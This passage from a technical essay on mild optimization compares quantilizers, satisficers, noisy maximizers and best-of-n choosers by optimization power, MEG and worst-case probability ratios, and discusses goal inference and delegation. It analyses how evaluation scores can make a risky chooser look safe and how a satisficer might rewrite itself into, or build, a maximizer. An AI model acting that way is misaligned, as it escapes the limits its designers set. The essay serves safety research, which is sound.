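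### What randomness does to a maximizer

The quantilizer, best-of-16 and both noisy maximizers score below the maximizer in every column. So randomizing lowers all of a maximizer's scores, whether the randomness comes from a deliberate safety measure, a limited search or error. The scores fall much faster on some measures than on others.

Optimization power is an average over outcomes, so it falls in proportion to how often the chooser acts at random. A chooser that maximizes 93.8% of the time and picks at random otherwise scores 0.938 × 10 + 0.062 × 1.44 = 9.47 bits.

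Unknown-utility MEG falls slightly faster. It is a KL divergence, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two choosers scores at most the weighted average of their scores. Here the weighted average is 9.38 and the mixture scores 9.05.

The same 6.2% of random choices lowers known-utility MEG from 10 bits to 3.56, because a Boltzmann policy gives small mistakes more probability than large ones. The noisy maximizer makes few mistakes, but they tend to be large, since a random draw lands about 512 places down the ranking on average. To allow for them, the best-fitting Boltzmann policy has to spread probability so widely that the best action gets only 3.1%, though the noisy maximizer takes it almost 94% of the time.

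This low score reflects the assumed model of error more than the chooser. An observer who assumed a noisy maximizer and estimated the rate of slips correctly would predict its choices as well as anyone can and credit it with the full 9.05 bits. Unknown-utility MEG also gives 9.05 bits, because it finds a utility function that puts the best action far above the other 1,023 and values those equally. A Boltzmann policy for that function matches the noisy maximizer exactly.

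Randomizing can raise some of a chooser's scores and lower others. If the satisficer drew at random from the top 64 actions instead of taking the 64th best, it would become the quantilizer. Its optimization power would rise from 4 bits to 5.38 and its known-utility MEG from 2.57 to 3.56, because most of the top 64 actions are better than the one it takes now. Its unknown-utility MEG would fall from 10 to 4, and its largest ratio from 1,024 to 16.

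### One threshold, three sets of scores

The maximizer, the quantilizer and the satisficer in the table all take one of the top 64 actions, but their optimization power ranges from 4 to 10 bits and their largest ratio from 16 to 1,024. A satisficer with this threshold therefore has no single score.

The satisficer that takes the 64th best action scores as the mildest of the three on both measures that use the utility function. However, its largest ratio is as high as the maximizer's because it always takes the same action. If that action causes hidden harm, the satisficer causes that harm every time.

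Optimization power and known-utility MEG depend on how we write the utility function. If we use a two-valued pay-off like Simon's, with a utility of 1 for the top 64 actions and 0 for the rest, the maximizer, the quantilizer and the satisficer all score 4 bits on both measures. All three always get the highest possible utility, which a random choice would get one time in sixteen. The 6.2% noisy maximizer, which had tied with the quantilizer, now scores lower, with 3.77 and 3.46 bits respectively, because some of its errors fall outside the top 64. So the two-valued utility function separates the quantilizer from the noisy maximizer, but no longer separates it from the maximizer. The last two columns of the table don't use the utility function, so they don't change.

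### Systems that pursue something else

The minimizer scores zero on optimization power and 10 bits on known-utility MEG, the largest possible difference between the two measures. Its optimization power is zero because a random choice always does at least as well as the worst action. MEG is equally high for reliable minimizing and reliable maximizing, unless we adopt the sign adjustment that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, which would give the minimizer −10 bits.

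The maximizer of an unrelated goal can get almost any score on the first two measures, depending on where its favourite action falls in our ranking. If the action ranks 100th, the chooser has 3.36 bits of optimization power and 1.92 bits of known-utility MEG, so it looks like a weak attempt at our goal. If the action ranks 512th, the scores are 1 bit and almost zero. If it ranks 925th, as far from the bottom as 100th is from the top, they are 0.15 bits and 1.92 bits. If the goals are unrelated in the sense that the action is equally likely to have any rank, the chooser's optimization power averages 1.44 bits, the same as a random chooser's.

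Unknown-utility MEG does better here. It gives the full 10 bits wherever the action lies, which correctly shows that the chooser's behaviour is highly concentrated. But it gives the same 10 bits to the maximizer, the minimizer and the satisficer, so it cannot distinguish them. An evaluator learns more by comparing it with the known-utility score. A chooser with 10 bits for some goal and 2 bits for ours either settles for less of our goal than it could get or pursues another goal, and neither makes it safe.

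### Ties between safe and unsafe choosers

The 6.2% noisy maximizer has the same average rank as the quantilizer, 32.5, so the two tie exactly on known-utility MEG. Whenever the base distribution is uniform and utility is linear in rank, a noisy maximizer that slips a fraction *q* of the time does about as well on average as a *q*-quantilizer.

The quantilizer and the noisy maximizer have very different guarantees. Suppose one action does 1,024 units of hidden damage and the others do none. A random chooser does one unit of damage on average. The quantilizer averages at most 16 units, whichever action is dangerous, as Taylor's bound requires. The noisy maximizer averages 961 units if the dangerous action scores highest.

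The difference also grows with the number of actions. With a million, a 1/16-quantilizer still has a ratio of 16, while a noisy maximizer that slips one time in sixteen has a ratio of more than 900,000.

The noisy maximizer that chooses at random 54% of the time ties with the quantilizer on optimization power because it scores the full 10 bits the 46% of the time that it takes the best action. But it serves the goal far worse than the quantilizer does, with an average rank of 277, and its known-utility MEG is only 0.49 bits. It is also dangerous despite its random choices, since its largest ratio is still 471.5.

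Each noisy maximizer ties with the quantilizer on only one of the two scores, so an evaluator could tell them apart by calculating both. But other choosers come close to the quantilizer on both scores. One such chooser takes the best action 10% of the time and the 36th best the other 90%. Its average rank is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 36 = 32.5, so its known-utility MEG is 3.56 bits, exactly the same as the quantilizer's. Its optimization power is 5.35 bits, and the quantilizer's is 5.38. Its largest ratio is 922, because it takes the 36th best action so often.

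Unknown-utility MEG distinguishes this chooser from the quantilizer, with scores of 9.53 bits and 4 bits respectively. But adding this third measure doesn't remove the problem. A chooser that imitates the quantilizer nine times in ten and otherwise takes the 32nd best action has 5.34 bits of optimization power, 3.56 bits of known-utility MEG and 4.19 bits of unknown-utility MEG. These scores are all within 0.2 bits of the quantilizer's, but its largest ratio is 117, about seven times the quantilizer's. If it imitates the quantilizer 99 times in 100, all three scores are within 0.01 bits of the quantilizer's, and its largest ratio is still 26.

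### Averages and the worst case

These ties are possible because the scores are averages, while the guarantee concerns the largest factor by which the chooser multiplies any action's probability. Unknown-utility MEG shows the difference most clearly, because here it averages the logarithms of those factors.

The quantilizer has the same unknown-utility MEG, 4 bits, as a chooser that takes one favourite action half the time and otherwise draws at random from the other 1,023. Every action the quantilizer takes is 16 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4. The other chooser takes its favourite 512 times as often as the base distribution does, which is 9 bits, and each of the others half as often, which is −1 bit. It takes its favourite half the time, so its average is also 4 bits. But the quantilizer can multiply the expected hidden cost by at most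 16, while the other chooser can multiply it by as much as 512.

On larger problems, an average of 4 bits rules out even less. With 2²⁰ (about a million) actions, a chooser can take one favourite action 24% of the time, draw at random otherwise and still average 4 bits. Its largest ratio is then about 250,000. If the favourite action is disastrous, the chooser causes a disaster about one time in four, compared with one in a million for a random chooser.

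The Rényi divergence, which Van Erven and Harremoës describe, connects the two quantities. It compares two probability distributions and has a parameter called its order. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities. As the order rises, the largest ratios count for more, and at infinite order the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as the order rises. They also show that the infinite-order version applies to sets of actions as well as single ones. If no action is more than 16 times as likely as under the base distribution, no group of actions is either, so an evaluator who is worried about a class of dangerous actions can use the same figure.

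A high average log ratio can show that a chooser is unsafe, because the largest log ratio is at least as large as the average. A chooser with 9.05 bits of unknown-utility MEG must have a largest ratio of at least 530, which fails our criterion if uniform choice is the right base distribution. A low average cannot show that a chooser is safe, because it sets no useful upper limit on the largest ratio, as the chooser with one favourite action shows.

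### A weak chooser with the same guarantee

Best-of-16 scores below the quantilizer on the first three measures, and its average rank is 60.7, compared with the quantilizer's 32.5. About 36% of the time, none of its sixteen draws lands in the top 64, so its choice falls outside that group. Yet its largest ratio is 15.9, just below the quantilizer's bound of 16.

Best-of-16 can only take an action that turns up among its sixteen draws, and the chance of that is at most sixteen times the action's chance of turning up in one draw. For finely graded rewards, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-*n* makes an outcome exactly *n*·Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the base distribution does, where F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than that outcome. F is never more than 1, so the ratio is never more than *n*.

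*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the probability that the best of *n* draws from a finite list is a given action. If one draw is no better than that action with probability F, all *n* draws are no better with probability Fⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all *n* draws are strictly worse gives the probability of taking that action. For the top action here, with *n* = 16, this is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁶, or about 1.55%, compared with 1.56% for each of the quantilizer's 64 actions.

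Beirami and colleagues also prove that the average, which is the KL divergence between best-of-*n* and its base distribution, is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. Many papers wrongly state that it equals this formula. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. On our problem the formula gives 2.65 bits for sixteen draws, which matches the exact value to two decimal places.

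Best-of-16 has nearly the same MEG whether or not we know its utility function (2.64 against 2.65 bits), so a Boltzmann policy for our utility function describes best-of-16 almost perfectly. Best-of-*n* is a Boltzmann policy for the utility function log F with β = *n* − 1, since Fⁿ⁻¹ = exp((*n* − 1)·log F). Near the top of the ranking, log F falls almost linearly with rank, as our utility function does. A Boltzmann policy fits the quantilizer less well, because the quantilizer is equally likely to take any of its 64 actions and never takes the 65th, and a Boltzmann policy cannot stop so abruptly.

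If the weak chooser draws 31 actions instead of 16, its average rank improves to 32.5, the same as the quantilizer's. Its optimization power is then about 5.7 bits, and both its MEG scores are 3.56. It looks milder than the quantilizer on unknown-utility MEG, where the quantilizer scores 4, but almost twice as risky on the largest ratio, at 30.6 against 16. The average and the worst case can therefore put the same two choosers in opposite orders. The quantilizer does better on the largest ratio because, by Taylor's optimality theorem, no chooser can reach an average rank of 32.5 on this problem with a largest ratio below 16.

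Best-of-*n*'s low ratio is also due to the small number of draws. With 1,024 draws, its largest ratio would be about 647. A quantilizer's ratio stays at 1/*q* no matter how thoroughly it searches, as long as *q* is fixed.

### What the gap reveals

For the quantilizer in the table, the average and largest log ratios are both 4 bits. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the two are equal only if the chooser draws from the base distribution restricted to some set of actions, so that every action it takes has the same ratio. The log ratio is then minus the logarithm of the set's base probability, which here is −log₂(1/16) = 4.

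A large gap between the two figures means that the chooser favours some of its actions much more than others, relative to the base distribution, so its average is a misleading guide to its worst case. The gap is 1.34 bits for best-of-16, 2.68 bits for the chooser that imitates the quantilizer nine times in ten, and 5.27 bits for the noisy maximizer that slips 54% of the time.

A gap of zero isn't enough to make a chooser safe. The maximizer, the minimizer and the satisficer also have no gap, because each draws from a set of one action. A gap of zero together with a low average identifies quantilizer-like behaviour, but the set may still be the wrong one. A chooser that draws at random from the *worst* 64 actions has the same scores as the quantilizer on known-utility MEG, unknown-utility MEG and the largest ratio, and only its optimization power, 0.05 bits, distinguishes it. Taylor's bound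 limits this chooser's hidden cost just as well, but the chooser would be useless for the task.

A small gap between the average and largest log ratios doesn't rule out a quantilizer either. In the trading example, the cut-off fell in the middle of plan 7, so the 0.1-quantilizer took that plan only slightly more often than the human traders did, but took the three plans above it ten times as often as they did. Its average log ratio was 3.00 bits and its largest was 3.32. The gap caused by a cut-off falling within an action is small when no single action has much of the base probability.

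To use the gap, an evaluator has to see which action the chooser took, not just roughly how good it was. Suppose we sort the 1,024 actions by rank into sixteen blocks of 64 and record only the block. The maximizer, the quantilizer and the satisficer that takes the 64th best action then all land in the top block every time. All three score 4 bits on optimization power and on both versions of MEG, and all three have a largest ratio of 16. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that merging outcomes can never raise the average log ratio or the largest ratio, so the only error a coarse record can introduce is to make a chooser look less dangerous than it is.

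## What the choices alone cannot settle

It is harder to invent a utility function that fits a chooser's choices when the chooser has faced many different sets of options. But one kind of satisficer chooses exactly as some maximizer would from every possible set of options.

### A satisficer that passes for a maximizer

This satisficer always examines its options in the same order and takes the first acceptable one, or the last one on the list if none is acceptable. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) bases this rule on Simon's work. Suppose the options are five trading plans with expected profits, in the order examined, of 3, 8, 10, 5 and 7 units, and the threshold is 7. If all five are available, the satisficer takes the plan with an expected profit of 8 and never examines the one with 10.

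An observer could assign plans 8, 10, 7, 5 and 3 invented utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The satisficer takes plan 10 from plans 3, 10 and 7, and plan 5 from plans 3 and 5. In both cases it takes the plan with the highest invented utility, as it does for all 31 possible sets of these five plans.

We can build such a function for any fixed order. It ranks every acceptable option above every unacceptable one. Among acceptable options, it ranks earlier ones higher, and among unacceptable options, it ranks later ones higher. The satisficer then takes the top-ranked option in any set, so it makes the same choices as a maximizer of this function.

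According to Rubinstein and Salant's *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), a chooser's choices fit some preference order exactly when removing an unchosen option never changes its choice. The fixed-order satisficer meets this condition. If it took the first acceptable option, that option is still the first acceptable one after we remove any other. If nothing was acceptable, it took the last option, which is still the last.

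An observer who controls the order of the options can learn more. A maximizer that is never indifferent takes the same option however we shuffle the list, but a satisficer may not. Rubinstein and Salant prove, however, that the satisficer maximizes a preference with two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, and uses position on the list only to break ties. So shuffling shows that the chooser doesn't care how far profits exceed 7, but not whether it is a satisficer or a maximizer of Simon's two-valued pay-off. Often nobody can shuffle the list, as in Rubinstein and Salant's example of a researcher looking for a topic, whose ideas come to mind in some order.

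### One policy, several explanations

The utility function that fits a chooser's behaviour can even be the opposite of the one it has. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who has a clear idea of what would make him happy but, through some mistake in how he operates, always does what makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, and an observer who assumed he was maximizing his happiness would get his desires backwards.

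*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes an agent as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which is any rule for turning a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. The observer in the paper already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching for longer would not help. The observer only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

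Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the same policy regardless. Three explanations are always available:

- The planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the one above.

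When many explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. We can recover the policy from any explanation by running its planner on its reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Each of the three above is the policy plus a few instructions, so they are all close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so a rational agent with one reward function is about as simple as an anti-rational agent with the opposite one.

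The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which these basic steps are short. They also conjecture that any explanation people would accept for human behaviour is much longer than the three above. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The true explanation of an artificial mild optimizer might be much shorter, because a utility function, a base distribution and a value of *q* may take only a few lines to write, but even then it would only be about as short as the false ones.

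A quantilizer that draws at random from the best 64 of 1,024 actions is mild if it can rank all the actions and draws at random by design. A weak optimizer would behave the same way if it tried to take the best action but evaluated actions too crudely to tell the top 64 apart. So would a confused optimizer that wrongly believed those 64 actions all had the same result. All three have the same policy, so they get the same score on every measure computed from it. Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, but they note that their setting also covers pseudo-random ones.

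Taylor's bound also holds for all three, whatever the reason for their choices, but the reason affects how they respond to changes. If someone gives the weak optimizer a more precise evaluator, or corrects the confused one's false belief, that agent will start taking the best action every time. Its largest ratio will then rise from 16 to 1,024, while the mild optimizer's will stay at 16.

MEG limits the possible explanations by assuming the planner is a Boltzmann policy, so it treats every shortfall as noise. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one the observer has to supply because no amount of behaviour can establish it. They consider it too strong for people, whose mistakes are often systematic. It is also wrong for a quantilizer, which is designed to fall short.

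### Goals about what?

The observer also has to decide what the chooser's goals might be about. Every deterministic policy gets the top score for goals about its own actions, which is why the satisficer that always takes the 64th best of 1,024 actions scored 10 bits of unknown-utility MEG. Its score drops to 4 bits if we record only which sixteenth of the ranking the action is in, and to 1 bit if we record only which half.

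Suppose a program's decisions affect its profits only through the trades it makes, and nothing else connects the decisions with the profits. A result proved by MacDermott and colleagues implies that the program's goal-directedness score is at least as high for goals about trades as for goals about profits. In general, the score never falls as the goals move along such a chain from distant results towards the program's actions.

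Leaving a relevant variable out of the utility function can hide a goal completely. A mouse that hears "left" or "right" with equal probability and always obeys has an MEG of zero if utility can depend only on where it ends up, because it goes each way half the time. If utility can also depend on the instruction, its MEG is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction when measuring a system that follows instructions.

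An observer may also record the wrong variable. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, someone receives the files of candidates A and B in an alphabetical pile and chooses A. An observer might conclude that this person prefers A to B, when the person actually ignores the contents and prefers whichever file is on top.

### What counts as chance

MEG compares a chooser with uniformly random choice, while a quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution. In the 1,024-action problem, the base distribution was itself uniform. Suppose instead that it describes a careful human who would consider only 64 of the 1,024 actions and be equally likely to take any of them. A 1/16-quantilizer would then draw from the best four of the 64. Its entropy would be 2 bits, so its unknown-utility MEG would be 10 − 2 = 8 bits.

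This is twice the score when the base distribution covered all the actions, even though *q* and the largest ratio of the quantilizer's probabilities to the base probabilities, 16, are unchanged. A chooser that imitated the human without optimizing would already score 10 − 6 = 4 bits. So half of the quantilizer's score comes from the human's caution and half from its own selection.

The opposite mistake, treating a risky chooser as mild, is more dangerous. A chooser that picks uniformly from all 1,024 actions has a 94% chance of taking one that the careful human would never take, yet its MEG is zero, the mildest possible score. For those actions, the ratio of its probability to the human's is infinite, so there is no limit on how much more damage it might do than the human.

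An evaluator who trusts a particular base distribution could use it in place of uniform choice. For unknown-utility MEG with a distinct outcome for each action, the evaluator would subtract the average log probability that the base distribution gives to the chooser's actions, instead of the score of a uniform guess. The quantilizer then gets 4 bits in both versions of the problem. For known-utility MEG, each Boltzmann policy would choose action *a* with probability proportional to P(a)·exp(β·U(a)), where P is the base distribution.

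Whether a choice counts as uniform depends on how we list the actions. A mouse that tosses a fair coin to decide between left and right scores zero. Suppose we now distinguish three ways of running left, which the mouse uses equally often. There are then four actions, and a mouse choosing uniformly among them would go left three times in four. Our mouse still goes left only half the time, so if utility can depend on the action, it scores 0.21 bits.

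### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want to eat it now or later. They also distinguish trying to win a tennis match from trying to win it by a certain margin.

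A tennis player who eases off once she is well ahead could be mildly optimizing her margin or maximizing her chance of winning. Whether she counts as a mild optimizer depends on which goal we choose to measure, and her play may fit both goals equally well.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The causal models behind MEG assume a single agent, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that calculations that include such mutual guessing quickly become intractable.

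Their philosophical argument is that several different ascriptions of goals can predict a system equally well, and all of them are acceptable under Dennett's approach, which MEG follows. They conclude that a measure based on this approach shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, rather than revealing an underlying property of the system.

MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this, since MEG measures only the evidence that the chosen variables provide. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

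The two positions are therefore compatible. Anyone who uses the same variables, baseline and class of utility functions will get the same score, but an observer cannot report that score as a fact about the system alone. The objection is weaker against the largest probability ratio, which we can calculate without ascribing any goal or planner to the chooser. But this ratio still depends on the base distribution and on how finely we record the actions.

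### Changing what the actions do

Observers can also intervene. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. It contrasts them with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as any agent could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A measure based only on what the rock actually does might wrongly classify it as an agent.

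Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn this. It will also change its choice if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

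Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. They give each variable a mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule, and the ice and the cheese have their own mechanisms. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

The experimenter then cuts some of the causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should also stop responding to where the cheese is. The algorithm uses these responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

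Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions. Mild optimizers violate one of them, that every agent maximizes expected utility whatever the experimenter changes. Suppose a satisficing mouse accepts any direction with at least a 25% chance of cheese, and always considers right first. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the chance on the right falls from 70% to 30%. The mouse still accepts that chance and goes right, so this experiment gives no more reason to call it an agent than to call the rock one.

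A more drastic change would distinguish the satisficer from a maximizer. If the experimenter removes the ice and gradually makes cheese on the right less likely, a maximizer switches to the left when the chance on the right falls below 50%, but the satisficer switches only when it falls below 25%. The switching point reveals the satisficer's threshold, which the experimenter could never have learned by watching the mouse under the original conditions. But the experimenter must be sure the mouse knows about each change, because a confused mouse might also keep going right.

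Some systems cannot adapt once they are built. A thermostat doesn't adjust if somebody rewires its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, in the same way. The trained policy is fixed, so an experimenter would usually have to retrain such a system under new conditions to find out how it adapts.

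MacDermott and colleagues criticize the method because it gives only a yes-or-no answer and doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure, MEG, describes behaviour only in the situations a system meets, and suggest that calculating it under interventions might solve this problem.

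### Adding resources

Kenton and colleagues change how actions affect the world. Changing the chooser's resources as well helps distinguish a mild optimizer from a weak one, because a weak optimizer should improve when it can search more, while a mild one should soon stop improving.

We can calculate the difference between a weak optimizer and a mild one on the 1,024-action problem with a uniform base distribution. The weak optimizer draws *n* actions at random and takes the best. The mild optimizer also draws *n* actions but picks at random from the best sixteenth of them, so it approximates a quantilizer. With sixteen draws, the best sixteenth is a single action, so the two optimizers are identical.

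| Draws | Weak: average rank | Weak: largest ratio | Mild: average rank | Mild: largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60.7 | 15.9 | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| 64 | 16.3 | 62 | 39.9 | 16 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 227 | 34.4 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 647 | 33.0 | 16 |

No score based on choices made with sixteen draws could distinguish the weak optimizer from the mild one. With more draws, the weak optimizer's average rank approaches 1 and its largest ratio keeps growing. The mild optimizer's average rank also improves at first, because a larger sample gives it a better estimate of where the top sixteenth begins, but it levels off at about 32.5.

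The mild optimizer's ratio never exceeds 16. Each of its 16*m* draws has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a given action. If it keeps *m* of those draws, each kept draw has a 1 in *m* chance of being the final choice. The chance of taking that action is therefore at most 16*m* × (1/1,024) × (1/*m*), or 16/1,024.

The test requires making a system more capable before anyone knows whether it is safe, so an evaluator should add resources in small steps. Doubling the draws from 16 to 32 is enough to separate these two choosers, with average ranks of 31.5 for the weak one and 47.0 for the mild one.

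A system's responses to such tests are also behaviour, so they can have more than one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that observing an irrational agent in many tasks doesn't necessarily reveal what it wants. A chooser that stops improving may be limited by something other than search. The weak optimizer that cannot distinguish the best 64 actions would also level off at an average rank of about 32.5, however many draws it had. If it were given a better evaluator, it would immediately start taking the best action.

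## Whether mildness lasts over repeated choices and successors

So far, each chooser has made only one choice. A working system makes thousands, and some of those choices may change the system itself or create another one. Its score on a single choice may therefore poorly predict its behavior over time.

### Ten choices in a row

Suppose a quantilizer with *q* = 1/16 faces the 1,024-action problem ten times and treats each round as a separate choice. In each round, no action is more than 16 times as likely as under the base distribution, but any sequence of ten actions from its top 64 is 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely.

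If each round's hidden cost depends only on that round's action, the expected costs add up, and the total is still at most 16 times the base distribution's. The guarantee fails when the cost depends on the combination of actions across rounds. Suppose one trade from the most profitable sixteenth is harmless, but ten in a row crash the market. A trader who drew from the base distribution would make ten such trades in a row about once in a trillion attempts, while the quantilizer does so every time.

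The quantilizer could instead choose once among all possible ten-step plans, ranking them by total utility and drawing one from the top sixteenth. No plan is then more than 16 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the chance of a crash is at most one in 69 billion.

The table compares the two methods. All scores are in bits and cover the whole sequence. For optimization power, the default is ten random actions, and we rank results by total utility.

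| Chooser | Average rank per step | Optimization power | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG | Log of largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, *q* = 1/16 | 32.5 | 5.38 | 3.56 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten separate choices, *q* = 1/16 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 40 | 40 |
| One ten-step plan, *q* = 1/16 | 330 | 5.44 | 2.9 | 4 | 4 |
| One ten-step plan, *q* = 2⁻³⁷·² | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |

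The scores reflect the repetition only if the evaluator adds them up. Ten separate choices have 40 bits of unknown-utility MEG in total, but an average of 4 bits per step, the same as for one choice. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes the difference, since 40 bits out of 100 is the same share as 4 out of 10.

### The price of whole plans

Choosing a whole plan keeps the ratio at 16, but the plan is much worse. Its average rank per step is 330, compared with 32.5 for ten separate choices and 512.5 for random ones. As the last row shows, a plan quantilizer that does as well as ten separate choices still needs a ratio of about 160 billion, compared with about a trillion for the separate choices. By Taylor's optimality theorem, no other way of choosing plans can do that well with a lower ratio.

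Separate choices can also keep the joint ratio at 16, but only if *q* is about 0.76 in each round, which gives an average rank of 389. Choosing whole plans therefore works better for a fixed ratio, but the benefit per step shrinks as plans get longer. With a thousand steps and *q* = 1/16, the average rank is about 494, hardly better than chance.

The system also has to predict the results of a whole plan before it starts, and a plan that reacts to events must include a response to each of them. The designer needs a base distribution that is trustworthy for entire sequences of actions, not just single actions. Computing time is a smaller problem at *q* = 1/16, because the system can draw a few hundred plans and pick at random from the best sixteenth. But at the value of *q* in the last row, it would have to draw about 160 billion plans to expect one that qualified.

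*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids some of this work by assuming that costs are independent. In an MDP, or Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Under this assumption about costs, the best policy of this kind needs to consider only the current state, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The essay concludes that quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the assumption excludes costs such as a crash that requires ten aggressive trades in a row.

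### Satisficers that build maximizers

A system can also lose its mildness in a single choice, by handing control to something else. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer with the same goal always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected utility is at least as high with the maximizer in charge. If a complicated strategy would reach the threshold, the satisficer may find it less work to become a maximizer, which then carries out the strategy, than to carry it out as a satisficer.

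The argument shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to. If staying a satisficer also reaches the threshold, the result depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable actions. When a reader raised this objection, Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not reach the threshold.

Another reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, who enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she may take 9 or refuse them and get 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected winnings are 8.5, below her threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected winnings to 9, so rewriting herself is the only option that meets her threshold.

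Sally's trouble comes from satisficing one move at a time. If she chose a whole strategy at the start, she could plan to refuse the first prize, which also gives her an expected 9 paperclips. She would not need to rewrite herself, but she would play exactly as a maximizer does.

A satisficer that cannot edit its own code might build a maximizer instead, and the maximizer might keep running after the satisficer had met its goal. *Soft optimizer*, a reference page on mild optimization, likewise says that a self-modifying satisficer would probably find it satisfactory to replace itself with a maximizer. A designer could try to forbid this, but Armstrong thinks the ban would be very tricky to write. One of his readers points out that a self-replicating paperclip factory would be dangerous even if it were far from being a maximizer.

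### What holds a quantilizer back

MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. The quantilizer's bound covers building self-replicating factories as well as maximizers, so neither needs an explicit ban. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of building a maximizer, a 1/16-quantilizer's chance of doing so is at most 16 in a million.

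However, the quantilizer only has to build a maximizer once, and over 10,000 choices the chance that it does could be as high as 15%, compared with 1% for the base distribution. Building one may also not be rare in the base distribution. A person asked to make money on the stock market might well write a program that searches for the most profitable trades.

The quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve its own rule. It ranks actions by expected utility, and a successor that maximizes has higher expected utility than one that quantilizes, unless other agents punish maximizers. Replacing itself with a maximizer therefore ranks above staying as it is, and only the base distribution keeps the probability of that choice low. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the general problem robust delegation. The first agent decides what to build, but the successor is much more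 intelligent, so each has all the power in a different sense.

Smaller changes can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten generations draws its successor from the top sixteenth of possible designs. A particular line of ten designs can then be 2⁴⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, just as a sequence of ten trades can be.

### Scoring the decision to delegate

In this example, a machine has two buttons. The first makes ten random choices from the 1,024 actions. The second switches on a maximizer, which takes the best action ten times. The base distribution gives the second button a probability of one in a million. We use MEG to score only the choice of button, and with two options its known-utility and unknown-utility versions are equal. We measure optimization power from the results of the ten later actions, with ten random actions as the default.

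| Chooser | MEG of the decision | Average optimization power | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches on the maximizer | 1 bit | 100 bits | 1,000,000 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 bits | 50.7 bits | 500,000 |
| 1/16-quantilizer | 1 bit | 1.44 bits | 16 |

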